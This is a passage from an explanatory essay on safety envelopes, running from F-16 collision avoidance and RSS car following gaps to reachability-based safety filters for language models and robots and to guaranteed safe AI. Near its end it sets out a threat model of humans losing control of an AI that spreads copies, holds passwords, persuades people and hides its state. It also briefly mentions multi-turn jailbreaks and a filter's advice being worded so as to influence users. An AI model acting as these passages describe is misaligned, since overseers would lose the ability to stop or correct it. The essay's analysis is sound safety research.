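Agreement was easier because everyone wanted to avoid hitting the ground, so pilots and engineers could argue about timing without having to argue about what counted as harm. But this shared view was not enough to get the system built. Koltai and colleagues heard the saying that such accidents "weed out the weak" and found that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Several pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves. Its supporters had to present it as improving combat ability as well as safety, because combat systems were more likely to be funded.

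Agreement was also easier because the system interrupts the same pilot it protects. A pilot judging whether it intervenes too early weighs the protection against the interruption, so engineers could learn a good deal from that one person's judgement. Others are affected too, since the Air Force pays for a lost aircraft, and a second crew member or people on the ground may die because a pilot switched the system off. People can sometimes agree on a boundary even when the system protects one person and inconveniences others. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should reopen if there is any chance that somebody is in the way. Everyone else has to wait, but the wait is so short that few people object.

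Measurement probably did the most to turn pilots' and engineers' willingness to agree into a specification. Without it, pilots would have asked for fewer interruptions and engineers for bigger buffers, and neither could have shown how much was enough. The flights gave them a number that both could test, but it describes pilots who are not trying to land. Nearly all the unneeded interventions in Hook and colleagues' Cessna flights occurred near airports, where the pilot's intention matters as much as the time available.

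### A following distance built on assumptions

Nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, and engineers can measure the gap between two cars, but how large the gap should be depends on what other drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving technology.

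In the rule for following another car, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The car behind takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates throughout that time. It then brakes at a rate that one can reasonably expect of it. The safe gap is

gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_rear) − v_front²/(2b_front)

Here v and v_front are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and b_rear and b_front are the cars' braking rates. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

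Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car has a response time of one second, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 31.5 m and speeds up to 33 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 136 m to stop. The front car stops in 56 m, so the safe gap is 31.5 + 136 − 56, or about 111 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the safe gap is about 66 m.

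| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe gap | Gap in seconds at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 66 m | 2.2 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1.4 |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 47 m | 1.6 |

The formula is exact, but its answer is only as reliable as the braking rates used in it. A car that follows at 66 m and then brakes at only 4 m/s² would hit the stopped car ahead at 19 m/s (69 km/h). A larger gap reduces the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long, a motorway lane at this speed can carry about 930 cars an hour with the 111 m gap and about 1,520 with a 66 m gap. The larger gap delays drivers in the queue but mainly protects other people, so asking the passengers of one car what feels comfortable would not settle how large the gap should be.

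A proof cannot settle where the boundary lies either. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions, to prove that cars following the RSS rule do not collide with the car ahead and that the rule is optimal for motion along the lane. Both results take the response time and the braking rates as given, so they apply equally to the 66 m gap and the 111 m gap.

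### What counts as reasonable driving

Preparing for anything another car could physically do would avoid the choice, but it would rule out overtaking on a motorway. A car 1.5 m to the side could swerve across at 1.5 m/s and hit its neighbour a second later, and the neighbour might have no room to move away. A safety envelope that treated every other driver as an opponent, like the pursuer in the two-aircraft game, would leave a self-driving car with almost no safe states in traffic.

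RSS instead changes what counts as failure. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) supports this approach on the grounds that no single car can guarantee absolute safety by its own behaviour. RSS requires only that a self-driving car never cause an accident. The failure set then contains collisions for which the car is to blame, so being hit from behind by another driver at a red light does not count as a failure.

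Blame can't be measured as a physical quantity the way height above the ground can. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as drawing a line between assertive driving, which it permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids. The paper calls these notions fundamentally social because they depend on what a particular society accepts. For example, merging into a 20 m gap might be normal in one city and outrageous in another. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, so that engineers can work out what follows from them. This can reveal contradictions between rules, but it can't determine where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

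People can therefore accept the formula and still disagree about the values to put into it. A manufacturer that wants its cars to merge in heavy traffic has reason to assume firm braking by the rear car and gentle braking by the one in front. A pedestrian group or an insurer might prefer the opposite assumptions. Evidence on how people drive can narrow the range of values, but it can't determine whether the standard should cover 95% of drivers or 99.9%. A rule based on common behaviour also reflects common bad habits, such as following too closely.

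### What the standards settle

Standards bodies have made progress by agreeing on which assumptions a developer must consider. IEEE (2022), an engineering association, published standard 2846 that April. It gives a minimum list of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios for the safety models in automated driving systems. A developer must consider how hard a car ahead might brake, for example, but the standard does not prescribe a number, so two companies could both comply while one keeps a gap of 111 m and the other 66 m. A companion white paper from IEEE shows how several formal models use such assumptions, and another reviews measurements of how road users move.

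According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), amendment 2846a, published that month, adds further scenarios and types of road user to the standard. A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321, appeared in April 2025 and gives developers step-by-step guidance on applying the original standard. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators sometimes attend as observers. Pedestrians and ordinary drivers have no vote in the group, whereas the engineers in the F-16 study consulted the people the system would interrupt.

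UN Regulation 157 goes further and sets specific numbers. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed without constant supervision by the driver. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automated lane changes.

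Under the regulation, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a slower car that cuts in ahead, the regulation turns this phrase into a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed if the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A later or more sudden cut-in falls outside this requirement.

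Like the F-16 study, guidance attached to the regulation uses human performance as a benchmark. It includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If this driver could have avoided a crash, the automated car should too. The model represents what a good driver could manage, whereas the F-16 benchmark was based on when pilots would choose to act. Neither benchmark requires the machine to prevent every accident that a computer could prevent by reacting faster than a person.

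The regulation also made agreement easier by limiting the system to roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and that have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. This excludes many of the people whose behaviour is hardest to predict. Even on these roads, the required following gap depends on particular assumptions. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires a gap of 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the RSS formula gives 33 m if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and 49 m if it brakes at 4 m/s². A gap of 1.6 seconds is enough if both cars brake equally hard and the rear car responds within 1.6 seconds without speeding up first.

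For aircraft, the ASTM standard on run-time assurance, F3269, deals with the architecture but has no equivalent of the 1.5 seconds. The 2017 version covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 version extended this to aircraft systems in general. A company could follow that architecture in a light aircraft and still build a system that interrupts a third of all flights. It would have to work out with its pilots and the aviation authority how early the system can intervene.

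## Safe sets computed for language models and robots' learned world models

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that a chatbot and its user form a feedback system, in which each reply changes what the user does next. They also argue that the mathematics of safe sets can keep this system away from harm, even though a conversation, unlike an aircraft, has no short list of state variables and no known laws of motion.

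### Conversation as a system with feedback

In one of their examples, a child whose parents are out asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to pour the kernels into a bowl and, in a later reply, to put the bowl in the microwave. Neither reply looks dangerous, but the child may have picked a metal bowl. Once the microwave is running, a warning from the chatbot may come too late to prevent a fire. The chatbot could have prevented it several turns earlier by telling the child to use a microwave-safe bowl.

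Developers usually train a chatbot to score well on people's preferences, so a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. Bajcsy and Fisac separate these preferences from critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. They treat needs as hard constraints, so helpfulness cannot make up for violating one. The states that violate a need form the failure set.

A chatbot has no direct access to the state of the world or the user's beliefs and intentions, which are all part of the full state of a conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define the safe set over the chatbot's own internal state, the numbers in which the model encodes the conversation so far. An internal state is safe if the AI can continue in some way that avoids failure whatever the user does, within assumed limits.

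A learned world model, which replaces the physics equations used for vehicles, is a neural network that computes the next internal state from the current one, the AI's action, the user's action and any new observation. The user plays the role of the wind or the other pilot in a vehicle calculation, so the AI has to prepare for the most harmful response that the limits permit.

Designers have to choose those limits. If they assume the user might do anything, few conversations count as safe, because a child could use a metal bowl even after a warning. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could exclude people who knowingly do something harmful. But this would also exclude users who want to hurt themselves, and one of the harms the paper cites is a chatbot that fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm.

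Somebody must also specify the failures. Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways to do so:

| | People state the need | Nobody states the need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | Designers write rules in advance | The AI relies on common sense, for example that nobody wants an electric shock |
| Particular to one person | The user reports it, for example a severe allergy | The AI infers it from behaviour, for example that a topic distresses the user |

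The paper reports that GPT-4, when asked, correctly identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard. It presents this only as anecdotal evidence that a model could supply the common-sense part of the failure set.

Their safety filter, like a vehicle's, has a backup policy, a monitor and a rule for when to intervene. They prove that if the conversation starts in a state the monitor accepts, the filtered system never enters the failure set, whatever the main model proposes and whatever the user does within the limits. As in Black-Box Simplex, the backup can be poor as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether the backup will work.

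The theorem covers only failures that the AI can infer from its internal state. A chatbot that makes a racist remark without detecting its effect on the user could satisfy the theorem and still do harm. The world model can also be wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would still allow rare but catastrophic failures.

### A language model trained to predict failure

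*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, 2025) presents a filter of this kind. Most guardrails for language models classify an output as harmful and block it. Blocking doesn't help if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle, because the car keeps moving.

The guardrail, ReGuard, is a retrained version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. It takes a text description of the situation and scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word), treating each token as an action. The score estimates the safety value after that action. A negative score means predicted failure, and the action with the highest score is the proposed recovery, so the same network serves as both monitor and backup.

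ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator, which reports the distance to failure, ℓ, after each action. The training uses a discounted form of the safety value:

V = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ × min{ ℓ, best V at the next step }, with γ = 0.99

The discount makes the repeated updates settle on a single answer, but it also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose ℓ is 5 until an unavoidable failure, then stays at −1. At n steps before the failure, V is 5 − 6 × 0.99ⁿ, which is positive when n is 19 or more, so the state looks safe even though failure is unavoidable. This hardly matters for a car that can turn away within a few steps, but it could matter for harm that builds up over a long conversation.

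Reinforcement learning can turn a language model's output into gibberish, so developers usually penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. That penalty would shift ReGuard's scores, and zero would no longer mark the edge of the safe set. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict ReGuard to tokens that were likely under the original model.

#### Driving from a text description

In the first task, a car travels at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles. Its true state consists of three numbers, two for position and one for heading. Every half-second, the model receives a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the road, so ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The description takes up 370 tokens, each encoded as 1,024 numbers, so ReGuard uses about 379,000 numbers to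 represent the car's three-number state.

Each system first drove the car by itself:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard came close to the filter that had the true state and far outperformed much larger models. But it was trained on this task, while the larger models were only given a prompt, and both GPT models now have successors. The table is therefore better evidence that training on consequences helps than that there is any limit on what a general model can do.

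Pandya and colleagues then compared ReGuard's prediction for each proposed action with what happened when the car took the action and ReGuard tried to keep it safe afterwards. ReGuard had correctly predicted 99% of the successful recoveries but only 56% of the failed ones, so it would let through 44% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail.

The reason is that ReGuard's scores closely match those of the filter with the true state, which drives better than ReGuard does. ReGuard predicts well whether an excellent driver could still save the car, but it overestimates its own ability to recover. In the terms used for vehicles, it needs the recovery region of its own backup but approximates the largest safe set. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem requires the monitor to predict correctly whether its own backup can recover. A safety margin above zero could compensate for some of this error.

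A high score on this measure isn't enough either. GPT-5 labelled nearly every action unsafe, so it correctly labelled 92% of the unsafe actions but only 2% of the safe ones.

In the next test, three Llama models of increasing size drove the car, and the guardrail took over only when it predicted failure. ReGuard gave the best success rate with all three, without being retrained for any of them. The team compared it with Llama Guard, a text-safety classifier that they retrained on 200,000 driving examples to predict whether the next move would cause a failure. Llama Guard had the fewest failures because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm, but its success rate was no better than that of the models without a guardrail.

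Adding a recovery policy to Llama Guard barely helped, because Llama Guard checked only one move, or 5 m, ahead and its alarms came too late. A car with a turning radius of 12 m that is heading straight for the edge of the road needs about 12 m to turn away.

#### Keeping a shopping cart under budget

The second task is a simulated online shop. The cart holds up to ten items, and the model can remove at most five before checkout. The total must end up within the $50 budget, so ℓ is the budget minus the total.

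A single wrong click can make failure unavoidable. Suppose the cart contains five items at $20 and five at $9. Removing the five $20 items leaves $45. If the model first removes a $9 item, the lowest total it can reach with its four remaining clicks is $56.

ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight test carts, and so did GPT-4o without any training on the task. Before retraining, the small model succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped. The task can also be solved exactly without a neural network, by repeatedly removing the most expensive item. GPT-4o did this in the one example that Pandya and colleagues describe.

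#### Advising a simulated driver

In the third task, the model can't steer and has to persuade a driver, played by another language model. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this task tests only how well it words the advice. One driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent. ReGuard's prompt included this information.

When ReGuard gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% for advice from the original small model. With the driver who wanted urgency, the figures were 53.3% and 42.9%. In a separate test, ReGuard gave advice only when it judged the driver's intended action dangerous:

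| Driver | Reached the goal: no advice | With advice | Failed: no advice | With advice | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

With the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capitals. This was useful, but it is also a way to influence people. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that methods for predicting how users respond could help someone build systems that manipulate those users.

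In all three tasks, a formula in the simulator determined what counted as failure. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, but note that statistical tests on the trained system could provide a limited one. They add that many tasks have no simulator that reliably detects harm, and that ReGuard is trained on only one fixed definition of failure.

### Steering the text itself

Other researchers apply control theory directly to a model's output. Pandya and colleagues include in this group, among others, Karnik and Bansal's *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) and Miyaoka and Inoue's *CBF-LLM* (2024), named after control barrier functions. A third, *Steering Dialogue Dynamics* by Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), is about jailbreaks in which a user gradually gets a model to break its rules over several turns.

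A simple barrier rule for text could use a classifier's score, h, which is positive when the text so far is acceptable. A filter would allow a next word only if the new score is at least 70% of the old one. If h is 0.5, for example, the next word must keep it at 0.35 or higher. As long as h starts above zero and some word always passes, h stays above zero.

This guarantee holds for the classifier's score but not for the harm itself. "Put the bowl in the microwave" could score perfectly regardless of what the child's bowl is made of. Pandya and colleagues criticise guardrails, including Karnik and Bansal's, for relying mainly on such textual proxies for harm.

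They also measured how much the source of the labels matters. They trained a driving policy, modelled partly on Karnik and Bansal's approach, that learns from a safety label for each action. When the labels came from the filter with the true state, the policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs, slightly more than ReGuard. When a language model labelled the actions instead, the figure fell to 44.4%. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the quality of the labels. Most harms in conversation have no equivalent of the true-state filter to provide good labels.

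### Spills and falling blocks

A similar problem arises in robotics, where some harms are easy to see but hard to express as a distance. To write a formula for spilling sweets from an open bag, an engineer would have to model the soft bag, its contents and the robot's grip. Nakamura and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise failure from camera images and used its output as ℓ. They then computed the safety value inside a world model learned from such images.

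The first test was a car avoiding a round obstacle, where the exact safe set was known. Of 250 starting states in that set, the version of the filter that used images kept the car safe from 240, and a version given the true state did so from 246. But the result depended on the world model's training data. When that data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

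In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The simulator labeled a block as fallen when it leaned to within about 57° of the table. In one recording, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip. The classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when they were down. Over 50 trials, a block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%.

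The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers labelled the failures themselves, in images from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations of spilling. To get a controller that would spill, they trained one on demonstrations with a sealed bag, from which it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. The filter made no difference to the result for a well-trained controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

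The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags are stiffer, and the world model had never learned how they move. The method has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the safety value can add up.

### Situations the model has never seen

A world model can make large errors when it predicts situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on recordings in which a car never entered a certain forbidden area. When they used it to predict a drive into that area, the car in the prediction vanished and reappeared somewhere safe, so a filter that relied on this prediction would approve the drive.

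Their remedy is to treat unfamiliarity as a failure in its own right. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions disagree. If u is the disagreement and ε is the highest level they accept, the new distance to failure is

min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or if the networks disagree too much. The filter therefore steers away from actions whose consequences the model can't predict, as well as from known harms.

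A statistical method called conformal prediction is used to set ε. Suppose 99 recordings are held back from training and each is scored on its highest levels of disagreement, ignoring a few outliers. If ε is set at the 95th-lowest score, a new recording of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations. It doesn't cover how many dangerous unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, or the filter as a whole.

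They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |

With the extra protection, the filter overrode the controller in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter that covered only known failures. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded failures on a real arm playing Jenga, and the tower collapsed less often with the new filter than with the older one. The training data still included labels for known failures. The disagreement measure needed no labels, but it can't distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty.

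### Constraints stated in words

Each of these filters enforces one definition of failure, and changing that definition usually means retraining the filter. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". They tested it on simulated robot arms in 50 scenes per task. The ordinary controllers did not account for the constraint, and the stacking controller always reached for a wrong block unless the filter stopped it.

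| Task and measure | No filter | Filter given true positions | Filter using camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: share of dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: picked them in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |

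The filter responded to the wording. In scenes for the first task with one forbidden and one permitted object, the controller steered the arm towards each in turn. The arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the collision rate rose to 52%. Even the 26% rate for familiar objects is far too high for a safety device. The wiping robot avoided some collisions but left most of the dirt.

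Although users could state the constraint in words, the team defined failure as a distance measured by the simulator. They had hoped that a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could tell from a picture whether the robot had violated the constraint. They tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 harmless ones. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% but raised a false alarm on 64% of the harmless images. The team concluded that the models were not reliable enough to define the failure set. Their filter is not guaranteed to enforce the constraint as the user words it.

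### Moving a filter to another robot

A safe set is specific to a particular machine. Two robot arms can move their hands along the same path while one arm's elbow hits an obstacle and the other's clears it. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) therefore gave a single filter information about the position and motion of every link in the arm. They trained it on four two-armed robots at a time and tested it on a fifth, using five simulated tasks with an obstacle in the way.

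Without a filter, the robots hit the obstacle in 64.1% of runs. The filter reduced this average to 39.8% on the robots it had trained on and 49.8% on the robot left out, but its effect varied widely between robots. When the filter had trained only on the other robots, the Franka-Panda's collision rate still fell from 66.0% to 60.4%, even though it has seven joints in each arm and the others have six. The Piper's rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0%.

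Failure was again measured by a distance, this time between a set of spheres around the robot and a box around the obstacle. Tabbara and colleagues give no formal guarantee for this filter either. Speed would also be a problem on a real robot. The filter is supposed to check 25 commands a second, which allows 40 milliseconds for each, but one full calculation took 73 milliseconds on the hardware they used.

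## Whether AI harms meet the conditions that vehicle envelopes met

In most of the experiments on language models and robots, a simulator supplied the definition of failure. Outside a simulator, somebody has to write that definition, and an envelope also needs sensors, predictions, a recovery and people who will put up with it. The F-16's ground collision system worked because its engineers could meet five conditions:

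1. Failure is a set of measurable states.
2. Sensors or records reveal the current state in time to act.
3. Engineers can set limits on how the state will change.
4. A trusted recovery exists.
5. The people affected accept the boundary.

The table tests five harms from AI against these conditions, with the F-16 for comparison.

| Harm | Measurable failure | State available in time | Limits on change | Trusted recovery | Accepted boundary |
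|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 hits the ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a 5 g pull-up | Yes, after flight tests |
| Agent overspends | Yes, a minimum balance | Yes, if records include commitments | Yes, without borrowing | Usually, by declining a payment | Yes, the account holder chooses it |
| Agent deletes data for good | Yes, no usable copy left | Yes, if someone tests the backups | Yes, if the agent can't reach the backups | Yes, by restoring a copy | Mostly |
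| Chatbot feeds a delusion | Not reliably | Rarely | No | Partly | Often not by the user |
| AI helps with a weapon | In narrow cases | Rarely in a conversation | No | Only before the answer | On the aim, less on the line |
| Humans lose control of AI | No agreed definition | Doubtful | No | Only early on | No agreed line |

### Money and files

Overspending is the AI harm closest to the vehicle case. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The failure set contains every balance below that cost, and the distance to failure is the balance minus the cost.

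Suppose the balance is $3,000, the threshold is $2,200, and the user's income just covers ordinary spending. The agent then signs a three-month contract for $300 a month that cannot be canceled. The balance is still above the threshold, but the third payment will take it to $2,100. The account is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, like the car doing 41 m/s at 100 m from the wall. A filter therefore has to subtract all commitments from the balance before comparing it with the threshold.

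The user's own spending acts as the disturbance. If the user's card has a limit of $200 a day and the filter reads the balance once a day, the filter needs to keep another $200 in reserve. Borrowing removes such limits. An agent with $10,000 of the user's money and a $40,000 loan can buy $50,000 of shares. If the price falls 30% overnight, before the agent can sell, the user has lost the $10,000 and owes $5,000 more than the shares are worth.

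Declining a payment is usually a safe recovery, although missing a rent or insurance payment also causes harm. The account holder chooses the threshold and experiences most of the interruptions, much like the F-16 pilot.

For deleted data, the failure set contains the states in which a needed file has no usable copy left. Let h be the number of backup copies minus one. If the agent has no permission to change the backups, none of its commands can lower h, so the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant, and we don't need to predict what the agent will do. The same holds if the agent overwrites a file with rubbish instead of deleting it.

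The rule over-approximates what needs protection. Because the computer can't identify which files matter, the rule protects junk along with the only record of an experiment, which takes extra storage. A nightly backup protects only last night's version, so a mistake at 5 pm can still destroy a day's work. A 30-day wait before permanent deletion would give people far longer to notice a mistake than the F-16's second and a half. But a customer who asks a company to erase personal data wants the deletion to be irreversible, so a rule that protects the company's files works against that customer.

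### Delusions, weapons and control

The harm done when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion meets almost none of the conditions. A psychiatrist can assess how firmly a patient holds a false belief, but the chatbot has only the text. A novelist, a radio amateur and a person in a psychotic episode could all type that they are receiving messages from a satellite.

Estimation is even harder when the harm is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is developing a delusion, and a detector catches 90% of these users while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 900 correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. At that rate, it might be tolerable to respond to each alarm with something mild, such as a less flattering tone, but not to lock the user's account.

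Engineers also have no equation for how a user's belief strengthens over weeks of conversation. If they prepare a chatbot for "any conceivable human behavior", as Bajcsy and Fisac recommend, it has no safe reply to a user who might treat any answer, or silence, as confirmation.

The chatbot could stop agreeing with the user and suggest that they talk to a doctor or relative. Unlike the pull-up, this recovery depends on the user's cooperation, and they can open another chatbot instead. A user with a delusion may also see the intervention as part of the plot they believe in, whereas a pilot who wakes up during an automatic recovery is grateful for it. Users could agree to such interventions in advance, when they are well, though many wouldn't expect to need them.

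Help with a weapon is hard to specify in a conversation, though easier at a machine. The harm depends on what the person already knows, which materials they have and what they intend, none of which the model can observe. Someone can also split a project into harmless questions and put them to several models. Nobody can take back a crucial answer once a model has given it, so any recovery has to happen before then.

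*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A DNA sequence is a string of letters, which a program can compare with a list of prohibited sequences before the machine starts. For that machine, the state is then fully known and refusal is a complete recovery. But the list can't include a pathogen that nobody has recognised as dangerous, and a buyer might divide an order among several suppliers. Most people would accept the aim of such a limit, but a vaccine laboratory might object to which sequences are prohibited.

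Loss of human control is the least settled of the five. A natural definition is a state in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, whatever they do. In the terms used for vehicles, such states form a backward reachable set, because every attempt at recovery would fail. To compute that set, engineers would first need to define a failure set and list the actions available to people and to the system. The state might include how many copies of the system exist, which passwords it holds, how much computing power it can use and which people it has persuaded. No instrument measures all of these, and the system might hide some of them.

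Switching the system off is a good recovery as long as people still control every copy. Dalrymple and colleagues propose related hardware limits, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, or that can be switched off remotely. These limits are much easier to define than control over AI in general.

As for acceptance, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Support for restraint is a start, but the F-16's pilots and engineers agreed on when the system should act only after they had a number from flights to debate.

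### The case that a usable specification exists

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general approach that they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts, all of which appear in the example of the car:

| Part | What it does | For the car and the wall |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs change the world | The equations of motion and the braking limit |
| Safety specification | Describes which effects are acceptable | Stay in front of the wall |
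| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or limits the probability that it doesn't | The proof that h never falls below zero |

They want society to choose the acceptable risk, ideally by collective deliberation, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their demand for theory as well as testing, but what counts as an AI harm is harder to agree on than what counts as a bridge collapse.

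The approach doesn't require a complete theory of human values. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. "Never give harmful advice" would be at level 2, where an AI system that nobody can inspect interprets a rule in ordinary language. A minimum bank balance would be at level 3, which consists of handwritten formal rules for limited properties.

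They concede that the rule about advice is hard to formalize. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that the specification would have to include. A rule against advice that the AI "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

They suggest looking instead for conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. The backup rule for files is one, because it guarantees that no file is lost but also forbids some harmless deletions. Such a condition can also be too strict to use. One of their examples is requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, which is much like keeping a robot safe by never letting it move.

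In 2022, David Dalrymple proposed a version of this idea for the largest risks and called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden. The hypothesis is that people can find a list of human-understandable features whose satisfaction would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and that it is feasible to satisfy them all. Each feature has a value of zero when fully satisfied and a negative value otherwise. A safety function h can be put in this form by replacing it with the smaller of h and zero, so that a car with 100 m to spare scores no better than one with 10 m.

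Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that there is less pressure to keep optimising. An AI told to make people as safe as possible might never stop restricting them, but one told to keep h above zero gains nothing by raising it further.

The hypothesis is more modest than a theory of everything people value, and the F-16 shows how much a narrow prohibition can achieve. But the hypothesis is only that a suitable list exists, and it does not include the list. One feature was enough for the F-16 because only one kind of crash was at issue, but a list meant to prevent every way a catastrophe could happen needs an argument that it is complete.

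The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, took up this approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems may do. Proposed applications included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains. Grid operators already measure voltage, frequency and load and have limits for each, so success there would be good evidence that the approach can work for harms that can also be measured and limited, such as overspending, but weak evidence that it can work for delusions.

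### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

Andrew Dickson criticized the wider programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies to symbols, so a guarantee about a physical machine can't be stronger than the match between the machine and its model. He thinks the gravest threats, such as an engineered disease, are too complicated to model well enough, and that even a perfect model would need starting data about human bodies that nobody could collect. He adds that a buyer who receives a device with a proof would still have to inspect the device.

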